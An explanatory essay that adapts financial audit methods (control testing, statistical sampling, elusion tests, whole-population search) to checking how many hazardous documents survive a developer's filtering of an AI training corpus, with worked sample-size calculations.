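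Staff sometimes have reasons to bypass the filter. An engineer might exempt a chemistry dataset because the filter deletes too much of it, or restore documents after a research team complains. The auditor gets the full list of recorded exemptions and restored documents, and checks who approved each one and why. Since that list may leave out unofficial exemptions, the auditor also searches the pipeline's code and access logs. A few mistakes don't necessarily make the control ineffective, because the PCAOB doesn't require a control to work perfectly every time.

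### Re-running the filter

Logs can be wrong, so the auditor also repeats some of the filtering. The auditor chooses batches of raw documents at random and runs the recorded version of the filter on them, using separate computers. The results should match the developer's, except perhaps for a few documents very close to the cut-off, because hardware can vary in how it rounds numbers. If the re-run deletes many documents that the developer kept, the developer probably used another cut-off or let the batch skip the filter.

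Financial auditors normally repeat a control on a sample of items because repeating it on all of them would take too long. An auditor testing a filter, however, may be able to rerun it on all the data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered data for a training run of 550 billion tokens in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. At that speed, the same processors would need about 27 days for the 10 trillion tokens in the example. This is possible only if the developer has kept the raw data.

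A perfect match would show that the filter operated as designed on every document, but not how many hazardous documents the design misses.

### Why one test is not enough

Financial auditors often test an automated control just once, or once for each type of transaction. Suppose the retailer's software blocks payment of any invoice that doesn't match an order. The auditor can submit one invoice that matches and one that doesn't. If the software handles both correctly, it should handle later invoices correctly too, as long as nobody changes the program. The PCAOB therefore generally considers automated controls less risky than those that depend on a person, provided the company's general controls over its computer systems work. In later audits, it also lets auditors confirm that the program hasn't changed instead of fully testing it again, a strategy called benchmarking.

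A classifier is as consistent as the invoice software, so if it misses a document once, it will miss that document every time. Unlike the invoice software, whose rule shows what it should do, a classifier learned its rule from examples, and nobody can tell by reading its code which documents it will get wrong. The fact that it caught one hazardous document is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the next one.

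Benchmarking has a similar problem. Even if the classifier hasn't changed since last year, this year's data may include types of text on which it performs worse. The PCAOB lists changes in the nature of a company's transactions among the factors that can make a control riskier.

A walkthrough doesn't work well for evaluating a filter's design, although the PCAOB says that one combining questions, observation and inspection of documents is ordinarily enough to evaluate a control's design. It can reveal an obvious gap in the filter, such as a missing language, but not the miss rate. The auditor has to measure that by sending known hazardous documents through the pipeline and counting how many the filter misses.

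### What published filters achieve

The best published illustration of how much the cut-off matters comes from medical text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi give results for the same classifier at three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (selects 5% of the corpus's tokens) | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Best F1 score | 85% | 15% | About 72% |
| Low (selects 20% of the corpus's tokens) | 99% | 1% | 45% |

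The middle precision figure follows from the classifier's F1 score of 0.78. The researchers filtered their corpus with the low cut-off and used the high one only to choose documents for the extra training updates that made their models worse at medicine.

If a corpus contained 1 million hazardous documents, a filter with a 15% miss rate would leave 150,000 of them in place, and one with a 1% miss rate would leave 10,000. The F1 score is a poor target for a safety filter because it gives precision and recall equal weight. A developer that tunes its filter for the best F1 score could leave many times more hazardous documents than the threshold of 20,000.

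Other summary scores can be misleading too. The same classifier has an AUROC of 0.98, which means a randomly chosen medical document has a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen document on another subject. A reader could easily mistake this for 98% recall.

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of about 98%, but this figure is little evidence of how the list performs on ordinary web pages. Of the 10,809 target documents in the test, 9,782 were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. O'Brien and colleagues took the other 1,027 from web documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list couldn't miss any of them. The list missed about 194 documents, which gives a recall of 98.21% with the web documents and 98.02% without them.

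Measured recall also depends on the accuracy of the test labels. Glarou and Jaggi measured their 99% against labels from a language model, which had an F1 score of 0.89 on 300 documents that they labelled by hand. Suppose a labeller recognises only 1,800 of 2,000 hazardous documents, and a classifier trained on its labels also misses the other 200. If the classifier catches 1,791 of the 1,800, its measured recall is 99.5%, but its true recall is under 90%. More than 100,000 hazardous documents would then remain in the invented corpus.

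Using a larger classifier may not solve this. Rathi and Radford trained a larger classifier on text labeled by a small, weak one. The larger classifier was better than the smaller one at judging individual tokens but worse at judging whole documents.

Rathi and Radford suggest using a very low cut-off to compensate for a weak classifier. In their experiments, removing more text gave larger models a better balance between losing medical ability and keeping other abilities, though performance fell in all areas. A low cut-off may therefore be a reasonable choice for a developer, but the auditor can't tell from it how much hazardous text is left. To estimate that, the auditor needs test documents reliably labelled by people who had no part in training the classifier.

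### Testing recall with known hazardous documents

In the example, the auditor collects documents from sources outside the developer, and three experts confirm that each one is hazardous under the written definition. The auditor mixes them with ordinary documents so that the developer's staff can't easily recognise the test. The auditor then sends the mixture through an isolated copy of the whole pipeline, because any test document that the filter missed in the live pipeline would end up in the training data. The auditor uses hashes to confirm that the copy has the same software and settings as the original.

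The developer has probably run a similar test itself. The PCAOB allows auditors to use work by company staff only if those staff are both competent and objective. The engineers who built the filter may be the most competent people available, but they have an interest in the result. Auditors also have to do more of the testing themselves when a control is riskier.

The miss rate matters because it determines how much hazardous text remains:

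surviving documents = hazardous documents before filtering × miss rate

A filter that misses 1% of 1 million hazardous documents leaves 10,000 in the data, which equals performance materiality. The auditor therefore wants evidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

The simplest test allows no misses. If the filter misses 1% of hazardous documents, it has a 99% chance of catching any one test document, and a chance of 0.99ⁿ of catching all n of them. The auditor chooses n so that a filter this bad has no more than a 5% chance of passing. For any miss rate and any acceptable risk:

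(1 − rate)ⁿ = risk

n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − rate)

= ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, which rounds up to 299

If the filter catches all 299 documents, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the filter's miss rate is below 1%. This means a filter with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time, not that this filter has a 95% chance of having a miss rate below 1%.

The test is hard on good filters. If the developer's claim is exactly right and the filter misses 0.5% of hazardous documents, the chance that it catches all 299 is 0.995²⁹⁹, or only 22%. Allowing some misses makes the test fairer but requires more documents. Each plan in the table gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%:

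| Misses allowed | Documents needed | Chance that a filter missing 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 18 | 2,665 | 92% |

An auditor therefore needs thousands of documents, rather than hundreds, to avoid failing filters that work well. The auditor may struggle to find that many hazardous documents, and collecting them creates its own security risk.

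The auditor has to choose a plan before starting. Suppose the filter misses one of 299 documents. The auditor then tests another 174, to reach the 473 required by the one-miss plan in the second row, and accepts the filter if it catches all of those. Because this auditor would also have accepted a filter that caught the first 299, a filter with a 1% miss rate has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the auditor wants the option of extending the test, the original plan has to allow for it with a larger sample.

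This test compares the filter with the regulator's limit and doesn't confirm the developer's figure of 99.5%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.5% would take a test of 598 documents with no misses. A filter with a miss rate of exactly 0.5% would pass that test only 5% of the time.

### What can undermine the result

The calculation assumes that the test documents are a random sample of the hazardous documents in the corpus. The auditor can't draw such a sample directly because nobody has a list of the hazardous documents. A collection from outside sources will probably contain too many documents of the easiest types to find.

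Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the 1 million hazardous documents are scientific papers, and that the filter misses 0.1% of the papers and 5% of the rest. Then 25,500 hazardous documents remain in the training data, which is above the threshold. The filter has a 74% chance of passing with no misses if all 299 test documents are papers, but less than a 0.1% chance if they match the true mix of sources.

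The auditor can reduce this problem by testing each source separately. Testing five sources would take 1,495 documents, with no misses allowed. But a collection of web pages can be unrepresentative in the same way, particularly if the auditor found them with search terms similar to the developer's keyword list.

The formula also assumes that each document is an independent test. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, which made their test set more varied. They rightly kept all versions of a paper in the same part of the data, so the classifier was never tested on a paper after training on another version of it. But four versions of one paper are less informative than four different papers. If a filter always caught or missed all four together, 300 documents based on 75 papers would count as only 75 tests. Catching all 300 would then show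 only that the miss rate was below about 3.9%.

Even an accurate miss rate doesn't give the number of surviving documents without the number that the corpus held at the start. The table shows how the two combine:

| Hazardous documents before filtering | Survivors at 0.5% missed | At 1% missed | At 2% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
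| 3 million | 15,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Estimating the starting number of hazardous documents from a random sample of the unfiltered corpus takes a lot of expert reading. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, experts who read 100,000 documents would expect to find about 10. Chance could easily make that 5 or 18, so a sample with 10 hazardous documents is consistent with anything from about 480,000 to 1.8 million in the whole corpus. If the filter misses 1% of them, the higher figure would leave about 18,000 hazardous documents after filtering, well above performance materiality.

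The documents that the filter deleted give a cheaper estimate. From the 90 or so hazardous documents in a sample of 1,000, the auditor could estimate that the filter deleted between 0.8 and 1.2 million hazardous documents in total. If R is that number and m is the miss rate, then:

surviving documents = R × m / (1 − m)

If R is 1.2 million and m is 1%, about 12,000 documents survive. This method doesn't use the developer's estimate of the starting number, but it relies even more on the recall test, because an auditor can't tell from the deleted documents what the filter missed.

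Passing the recall test doesn't justify a control risk of 5%, because that percentage covers only bad luck in the choice of test documents, not poor labels, an unrepresentative collection or a wrong starting number. If the filter passed every test, the auditor might cautiously lower control risk from 100% to 50%, which would raise the acceptable detection risk from 5% to 10%.

### When a failure is a material weakness

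In a financial audit, a material weakness is a failing, or several combined, in a company's controls that creates a reasonable possibility that they will miss a material misstatement. A company with even one material weakness can't claim that its controls are effective. Under *AS 2201*, the severity of a failing depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred.

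Here is how the auditor in the example might judge some possible findings against the threshold of 20,000 documents:

| Finding | Possible effect | Material weakness by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer exempted 500,000 scientific papers without approval | About 2,500 hazardous documents survive | Probably not |
| The logs don't record the cut-off for a fifth of the corpus | 30,000 survive in that part if the miss rate was 15% | Yes, unless a re-run confirms the claimed cut-off |
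| A large recall test puts the miss rate at about 3% | 30,000 survive | Yes |
| Anyone on the data team can add a source without sending it through the filter | No clear upper limit | Yes, even if nobody has done it |

The PCAOB requires auditors to consider related failings together. Eight unapproved exemptions like the one in the first row would leave about 20,000 hazardous documents, enough to reach the threshold.

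Another control can sometimes make up for a weak one, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. An alarm that goes off when the share of documents the filter deletes changes sharply would probably detect that the filter had stopped working. But if recall fell from 99.5% to 97%, the number of hazardous documents left in the data would rise from 5,000 to 30,000, while the number of deleted documents would fall by only about 0.2%. That drop is too small to set off the alarm, so the alarm couldn't compensate for a weak classifier.

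A failed test also doesn't necessarily show a material weakness. If the filter misses one of 299 test documents, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1.6%, which corresponds to 16,000 surviving documents. That is more than performance materiality, so the auditor would have no basis for relying on the filter as planned, but it is still below the threshold.

If the auditor finds a material weakness, the corpus may still be acceptable. The PCAOB notes that a material weakness can exist even when the accounts are correct. The developer could fix the problem and filter the data again. Otherwise the auditor would keep control risk at 1 and rely on tests of the filtered corpus, starting with a sample of the text the filter kept.

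The example's rule for the most dangerous documents doesn't fit this framework well. A single top-tier document is material if the auditor finds it, and about 50 would get through the filter even if the developer's claim were true. Under a strict reading of *AS 2201*, any realistic filter would therefore have a material weakness. The auditor could instead judge the filter only against the limit of 20,000 documents and report any top-tier documents separately. This would be more useful to the regulator, as long as the auditor explained that "effective" didn't mean the filter could be trusted to catch every top-tier document.

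## Sampling the filtered corpus

The auditor also has to read a sample of the text the filter kept, however well the filter did in its own tests. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on audit sampling, requires financial auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection. It also requires a sample large enough to keep sampling risk (the risk of being misled by an unrepresentative sample) acceptably low.

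An unlucky sample can lead the auditor to pass bad accounts, which the PCAOB calls incorrect acceptance, or to fail sound ones, which it calls incorrect rejection. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection mainly as a loss of efficiency, because further work ordinarily corrects the mistake. In a corpus audit, that work could mean reading another million documents.

Auditors may choose a sample by judgement instead of statistics, but the PCAOB expects a properly designed judgement sample to be about as large as a statistical one, or larger. The numbers below therefore apply to judgement samples too.

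### A simple random sample

Performance materiality in the example is 10,000 documents out of about 10 billion, or one per million. The formula from the recall test gives the number of documents the auditor must read, finding none hazardous, to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million

Reading every document at two minutes each would take one person 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. Three experts each reading every document would need 300,000 hours in total.

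Financial samples are far smaller because financial auditors tolerate much higher error rates. In the PCAOB's illustration, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control tests 60 items, finds no failures, and may conclude that the control is good enough. The PCAOB also notes that population size has almost no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. That holds when the tolerable rate is fixed, but the regulator's limit is a fixed number of documents. In a corpus ten times as large, a limit of 10,000 documents would be one in 10 million, and the auditor would have to read 30 million documents.

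This plan also rejects most good corpora. If the developer's claim is exactly right and 5,000 hazardous documents remain, a sample of 3.0 million will contain 1.5 of them on average and has a 78% chance of containing at least one. A fairer plan would allow up to 18 hazardous documents and pass such a corpus about 92% of the time, but it would require the auditor to read 27 million documents.

Suppose the auditor finds one hazardous document in the sample of 3.0 million. The FRC requires auditors to project the errors in a sample to the whole population, which here gives an estimate of about 3,300 surviving hazardous documents. That is below the developer's figure, but the plan has still failed, because the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16,000 survive. The developer might argue that the document was a one-off, but the FRC accepts this only in extremely rare circumstances,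 after extra work has made the auditor highly certain that the error isn't representative. Tracing the document's source is usually more productive. If that source skipped the filter, the auditor can examine everything else from it.

The FRC requires an auditor to count a selected item as an error if there is no suitable way to test it. An unreadable scan, or a page in a language none of the experts knows, would therefore count as hazardous. If just one document in 100,000 were like this, the sample would contain about 30 of them and the corpus would fail. The auditor therefore needs to arrange translators and better scans before drawing the sample.

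### What testing the filter saves

If the auditor has good evidence that the filter works, the acceptable detection risk rises and the sample shrinks. The table keeps audit risk at 5% and inherent risk at 1:

| Control risk | Detection risk | Documents to read | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0 million | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.3 million | 77,000 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 1.4 million | 46,000 |
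| Just over 0.05 | 99% | 10,000 | 330 |

Each halving of control risk reduces the sample by about 690,000 documents, or 23,000 hours of reading. Even the largest recall test in the previous section used fewer than 3,000 documents, so the auditor should test the filter thoroughly before drawing a sample. But the sample will still be large even if the filter does well. To justify reading only 10,000 documents, the auditor would already have to be almost 95% sure that the filter had left less than a material amount of hazardous text, and the opinion would then depend almost entirely on the tests of the filter.

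Auditing standards require some substantive work on every material account, however good the company's controls look. One reason is that no control can be expected to be completely effective, a premise the PCAOB includes in its own table of risks. A corpus auditor could satisfy the wording of this rule by reading 10,000 documents, but that would achieve very little. Even if the developer had never switched the filter on and all 1 million hazardous documents remained, the auditor would have a 37% chance of finding none.

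A rule for corpora should therefore specify the failure the sample must be able to detect. A sample of about 30,000 documents has a 95% chance of revealing that the filter never ran, and one of about 300,000 has the same chance of revealing that it missed a tenth of the hazardous documents. Both are far too small to test the developer's claim of 99.5%, but they could reveal failures that an auditor who trusted the filter's logs might miss.

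### Looking where the errors are likely to be

In monetary unit sampling, a financial auditor selects individual dollars at random and examines the item that contains each one. A pallet recorded at $100,000 is therefore 200 times as likely to be selected as a box recorded at $500. The FRC says this approach can result in smaller samples because it directs effort to the larger items. The retailer's inventory is worth $50 million, and performance materiality might be $1 million, or 2% of it. If the auditor selects 149 dollars and all of them belong to correctly valued goods, the auditor can be 95% confident that misstated goods make up less than 2% of the inventory's value.

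The method works well for overstated items, because an inflated value makes an item more likely to be selected, but badly for understated ones. Hazardous text that survives filtering resembles an understated item, because the developer's filter rated it harmless enough to keep. The auditor needs another measure to replace the dollar value.

One option is to weight selection by length. The auditor could select tokens at random and read the documents that contain them, so a 5,000-token paper would be five times as likely to be selected as a 1,000-token web page. Performance materiality is then 10 million tokens out of 10 trillion, which is again one per million, so the auditor still needs 3.0 million selections. This method helps if hazardous documents are longer than expected. If they average 5,000 tokens, performance materiality falls to 2,000 documents, and a simple random sample of documents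 would have to grow to 15 million. A sample of tokens would stay at 3.0 million selections, although the selected documents would take longer to read. Sampling tokens would also make the auditor less likely to select a short document with a dangerous amount of detail.

Auditors can also sample by classifier score, so that higher-scoring documents are more likely to be selected. The scores have to come from an independently trained classifier, because the developer's filter has already missed the hazardous documents that remain. Even the lowest-scoring documents must have some chance of selection, and each hazardous document found must be weighted by the inverse of its chance. A hazardous document that had a one in 10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000 documents in the estimate.

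It is simpler to divide the corpus into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. The PCAOB says this may reduce the sample size, and that auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk. A corpus auditor might read all of the 10,000 highest-scoring documents, for instance, and sample the rest. Suppose the auditor's classifier puts 100 million documents in a high-scoring group. The auditor expects most survivors to be there, and divides the allowance of 10,000 accordingly:

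| Group | Documents | Survivors allowed | Sample needed, with none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 100 million | 8,000 | About 37,000 |
| Low-scoring | 9.9 billion | 2,000 | About 15 million |

One reader needs about 1,200 hours for the high-scoring group and about 500,000 for the low-scoring group. The two samples together are five times as large as the simple random sample because the auditor has allowed very few survivors in the low-scoring group, which is enormous. Allowing 900 survivors in the high-scoring group and 9,100 in the low-scoring one would reduce the combined sample size to 3.6 million, and no other division does noticeably better. The auditor has to search the low-scoring group about as hard as before as long as all the survivors might be in it.

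Dividing the corpus helps only if the auditor has separate evidence about where the survivors are. If at least 80% of them are in the high-scoring group, a corpus with more than 10,000 survivors must have more than 8,000 there, and the sample of 37,000 is enough by itself. To test whether the share is that high, the auditor could take known hazardous documents that the developer's filter missed and check how the new classifier scores them. If 14 out of 14 scored high, the auditor could be 95% confident that the share was at least 80%. But a filter with a miss rate of 0.5% would have to process about 2,800 known hazardous documents to miss 14, and those 14 would have to be typical of the survivors in the corpus, which is hard to establish. The auditor would avoid reading millions of documents by trusting a classifier, as the developer did, and the chance that either the scoring test or the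 sample was misleading could approach 10%.

With two samples, the confidence level needed for each depends on how the auditor uses them. If the auditor accepts the corpus only when both samples are clean, testing each group at 95% is enough. A corpus with more than 10,000 survivors must exceed the allowance in at least one group, and the sample from that group has at least a 95% chance of containing a survivor. If the auditor instead calculates an upper limit for each group, whatever the samples contain, and adds the limits together, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low can therefore be nearly 10%. For joint confidence of 95%, the auditor has to set each limit at 97.5% confidence, which raises the sample sizes to about 46,000 and 18 million.

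### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers use a similar check in large American lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of files and hand over the relevant ones. Software or keyword searches pick out the likely files, and lawyers then read a random sample of the rest to see what the search missed. This is called an elusion test. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The equivalent for a filtered corpus is the share of the remaining text that is hazardous. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which an agreed order required one side to redo part of its search and run an elusion test.

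The samples are usually small. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), some early work used 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend a total of 2,400 because courts and lawyers are used to samples of that size. Of these, 1,600 would come from the documents the software excluded. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, the lawyers can conclude that no more than 0.23% of the excluded documents are. In the filtered corpus, 0.23% would be 23 million hazardous documents, more than 1,000 times the regulator's limit.

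A small sample can reveal little when relevant documents are rare. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) discusses a lawyer's search of 699,082 documents. The lawyer had decided in advance that the search would fail if a sample of 1,065 excluded documents contained a highly relevant one. None was highly relevant, so the search passed, but one was relevant to a lesser degree, compared with two of 1,507 in a sample taken before the search. Herbert Roitblat, an information scientist, pointed out that the two rates weren't significantly different, so the samples didn't show that the search had reduced the share of relevant documents. His best estimate was that it had found 28% of them.

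The main criticism of elusion is that a low figure can look like success. Grossman and Cormack imagine a review that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of the documents are relevant. Its elusion is only 1%, and they conclude that elusion by itself "conveys no useful information". The problem is greater in the example corpus, where 99.99% of the documents were harmless before filtering. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and three colleagues describe a case where elusion is 5% but recall is only 55%. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells review software. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends a test that estimates recall as well as elusion. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look higher than it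 is.

This criticism matters less in auditing a corpus than in a lawsuit. The regulator has limited how many hazardous documents may survive filtering, and an auditor can calculate how many did by multiplying elusion by the size of the corpus, as Grossman and Cormack acknowledge. The auditor therefore doesn't need recall to check the corpus against the limit, though judging the filter does require it.

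Sample size is the more serious difficulty. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a sample of 1,500 discarded documents that contains 10 relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. Discussing the 2012 case, the information scientist William Webber wrote that it is "very difficult to place a reassuring upper bound on a very rare event" by random sampling. The reply on the blog was that the law requires a reasonable effort, not perfection. That is fair in a lawsuit, where the cost of the search should be proportionate to the value of the case. A regulator worried about weapons can't accept it so easily, so corpus auditors can use the lawyers' procedures but need larger samples.

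Lawyers' document reviews also show the risk of repeated testing. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which reviewers estimate recall after every batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. They prove that true recall tends to be below the target when reviewers stop this way. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a test sample of 10 documents, average recall when the review stops is about 45%.

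A developer could benefit from the same effect by filtering again after each failed audit and asking for a fresh sample. A corpus with exactly 10,000 survivors has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts if the extra filtering removes none of them. As with the recall test, the auditor has to allow for this in the original plan. To permit three attempts, the auditor would plan each for a risk of about 1.7%, which requires a sample of 4.1 million documents per attempt.

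### Readers who miss things

All of these calculations assume that readers recognise every hazardous document they see, but reviewers can miss many. Grossman and Cormack cite a study of legal document review in which human reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, with an average of 59%. Experts with a clear definition of hazardous text might do better than lawyers judging relevance, but they would be looking for perhaps one document in a million, and it is hard to stay alert through months of harmless web pages.

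To measure this, the auditor can mix known hazardous documents into each reader's work and count how many the reader flags. The readers must not be able to tell which documents these are. Grossman and Cormack insist on this blinding because reviewers who know which group a document came from judge it differently, whatever their motives. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest letting reviewers reconsider afterwards, with the original classification in view, as long as someone logs every change. In a corpus audit, this second look could pressure experts to agree with the filter, so the auditor should report the results from before and after the second look.

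If readers recognise only a share of the hazardous documents, the auditor can compensate by dividing the sample size by that share. At 70%, the 3.0 million documents become 4.3 million. The same correction would let one reader screen every document and send anything suspicious to the panel of three experts for a decision. If the screeners passed on 70% of the documents that the panel would call hazardous, screening the 4.3 million documents would take about 143,000 hours, less than half the time the panel would need to read all 3.0 million. The correction works only if the known documents are as hard to recognise as the hazardous documents actually left in the corpus. If they are easier, the auditor will overestimate the share that readers recognise and choose too small a sample.

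False alarms distort a rare count even more than misses do. When nobody checks the flagged documents again, the auditor can try to correct for both kinds of error:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose readers flag 33 of 3.0 million documents, or 11 per million. They recognise 70% of hazardous documents and wrongly flag 10 harmless ones per million. Correcting for both errors gives about 1.4 hazardous documents per million, or 14,000 in the whole filtered corpus. But if the false-alarm rate is 9 per million, the estimate doubles to 29,000, which is above the regulator's limit, and if it is 11 per million, the estimate is zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely would require another enormous test, so it is much easier to have the panel examine the 33 flagged documents. This check can't find the hazardous documents that readers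 missed, because they are somewhere among the millions that nobody flagged.

### Combining model labels with expert labels

A language model can label far more documents than people can, but its mistakes would bias the count. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses a smaller set of expert labels to correct for them. In its simplest form:

estimated rate = rate according to the model + average of (expert label − model label)

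The model labels a large set of documents, 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless, and experts label a random sample of them without seeing the model's answers. If the model wrongly flags more harmless documents in the sample than it misses hazardous ones, the average difference (expert label minus model label) is negative, and the correction lowers the estimate.

Suppose the auditor applies this to the 1 million documents that the auditor's own classifier scored highest, and the model flags 6,000 of them, or 0.6%, as hazardous. Experts then label a random 10,000 of the 1 million. The model flagged 60 of these, but 20 were false alarms and it missed 5 hazardous documents, so the experts flag 45. The model therefore overcounted by 15 in 10,000, or 0.15 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.6% gives a corrected estimate of 0.45%, or 4,500 hazardous documents.

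The model's labels make this estimate more precise. With 95% confidence, the true number is between about 3,500 and 5,500. With only the experts' 45 finds, the range would be about 3,200 to 5,800, and the experts would have to label 18,000 documents instead of 10,000 to match the combined method's precision. The combined method is more precise because the experts and the model disagreed on only 25 documents, so the correction varies less from sample to sample than a plain count would. A worse model would save less work, but the correction would still remove its bias on average, provided the experts were right.

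The method is much less useful for the other 9.999 billion documents. If experts label 10,000 of those and never disagree with the model, the correction is zero, and the usual formula gives it a margin of error of zero. But a sample of 10,000 with no disagreements is consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model could have missed 3 million hazardous documents, three times as many as the corpus held before filtering. To rule out 10,000 misses, experts would again have to read about 3.0 million documents. Model labels can therefore reduce the amount of expert labeling where hazardous documents are fairly common, but for the rest of the corpus the auditor needs either a very large sample or a search of every document.

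## Searching the whole corpus and testing the trained model

Software can examine all 10 billion documents in the example corpus, which no team of readers could do. This removes the risk that an auditor's sample happens to miss hazardous text, but the auditor must then rely on the software to recognise such text.

### Searching for known documents

The search has to start from an outside source, as it does when a financial auditor looks for bills a company hasn't listed. A corpus auditor can take a reference list of hazardous documents, compiled by experts independent of the developer, and look for each one in the filtered corpus.

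A program can easily find exact copies by calculating a hash for every document in the corpus and comparing it with the hashes of the listed documents. At 16 bytes each, 10 billion hashes take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses copies with added text, such as the menus and adverts that web pages often put around a document.

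Searching for passages avoids this problem. A suffix array is an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find a passage, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the passage, and repeats. With 10 trillion positions, the search would take about 44 steps and the index would need roughly 60 terabytes of storage. Researchers have built such indexes for collections of several trillion tokens, so the job is large but realistic.

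To find near-copies, a program can split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measure the overlap between two documents:

J = sequences found in both documents / sequences found in either

Measuring J for every listed document against all 10 billion would be slow, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash. It gives every sequence a random number and keeps the lowest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number is J. The program repeats this 100 times with new random numbers, arranges the results in 20 groups of five, and compares two documents in full only if they match on all five numbers in at least one group:

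chance of a full comparison = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

The search has a 99.96% chance of matching two documents with an overlap of 80%, but the chance falls to 47% at an overlap of 50% and 5% at 30%. Small edits can bring the overlap, J, below the 80% that the example claim uses for near-copies. Replacing one word in every 20 changes a quarter of the five-word sequences and reduces J to 60%. The auditor should therefore search with a looser setting and have experts check the matches. Even then, the search would miss translations and summaries, which share hardly any sequences with the original.

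A known-item search is most useful for the most dangerous documents. Under the example's rules, even one top-tier document is material, but a random sample would almost certainly miss all of them if the corpus contained 10. If all 10 are on the reference list, an exact search finds every unaltered copy.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the list has 2,000 documents and none of them is in the filtered corpus. The filter may have removed them, or the developer may never have collected them. To find out which, the auditor has to run the same search on the raw data. If 600 of the listed documents are in the raw data, the filter removed them all, and the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses less than 0.5% of documents like these. If none are, the search provides no evidence about the filter.

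As in the recall test, the documents may be unusually easy to catch, because experts tend to list well-known documents and the developer may have trained its classifier on the same ones.

The auditor should keep the list secret until after hashing the corpus, because a developer that obtained the list could delete only the documents on it and pass the search.

### Scanning every document

The auditor can look for hazardous documents that are on nobody's list by running a classifier over everything the filter kept. This classifier has to be stronger than the developer's, which has already passed most of these documents or was never run on them. Scanning every document removes sampling risk but not detection risk, because the classifier can still rate a hazardous document as harmless.

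False alarms are the main practical problem. If the classifier wrongly flags just 0.1% of the harmless documents, it produces about 10 million false alarms. At most 5,000 hazardous documents remain, according to the developer's figures, so even if the classifier caught them all, only about one flag in 2,000 would be correct. Reading every flagged document at two minutes each would take 333,000 hours, more than three times as long as reading the simple random sample.

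A language model could first review the documents the classifier flagged. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms, and experts spend about 3,400 hours reading the 103,000 or so documents it passes on and confirm that 3,000 are hazardous. The auditor still doesn't know how many hazardous documents the corpus held. The total would be 5,000 if the classifier and the language model together recognised 60% of them, but 20,000, which is the regulator's limit, if they recognised only 15%.

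The auditor could instead have experts read a random sample of the flagged documents. If 3,000 of the 10 million flagged documents are hazardous, a sample of 100,000 should contain about 30 of them. From a sample with 30, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the full set contains between about 2,000 and 4,300 hazardous documents. This takes about as much reading and doesn't rely on the language model, but it gives the developer only about 30 documents to delete instead of 3,000.

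### Rules for testing a whole population

Financial auditors increasingly use software to check every transaction in an account. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on this, which it says apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the reasons for them. The PCAOB expected such a check to flag "dozens or even hundreds" of items, not 10 million. Auditors must determine whether the flagged items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls.

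The PCAOB lets auditors investigate flagged items as a group in some cases, such as when changes in exchange rates explain all the differences between invoices and payments. In a corpus, thousands of flags might come from copies of one laboratory safety notice, and experts could clear those together. Documents from the same website may have nothing else in common, so clearing them as a group could leave a hazardous one in the corpus.

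Auditors who test only selected items must also test the rest if there is a reasonable possibility that the rest contains a material misstatement. That possibility exists for the billions of documents the scan doesn't flag, because performance materiality is only one document per million. The auditor still needs to test a random sample of them.

Several people asked the PCAOB whether an auditor has sufficient evidence after analyzing a whole population and flagging nothing. The PCAOB declined to set a rule because circumstances vary. It noted that an auditor who matches all of a company's invoices to its shipping records may still need evidence from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders. Its amendments don't specifically address artificial intelligence, so they don't establish how far an auditor may rely on a classifier.

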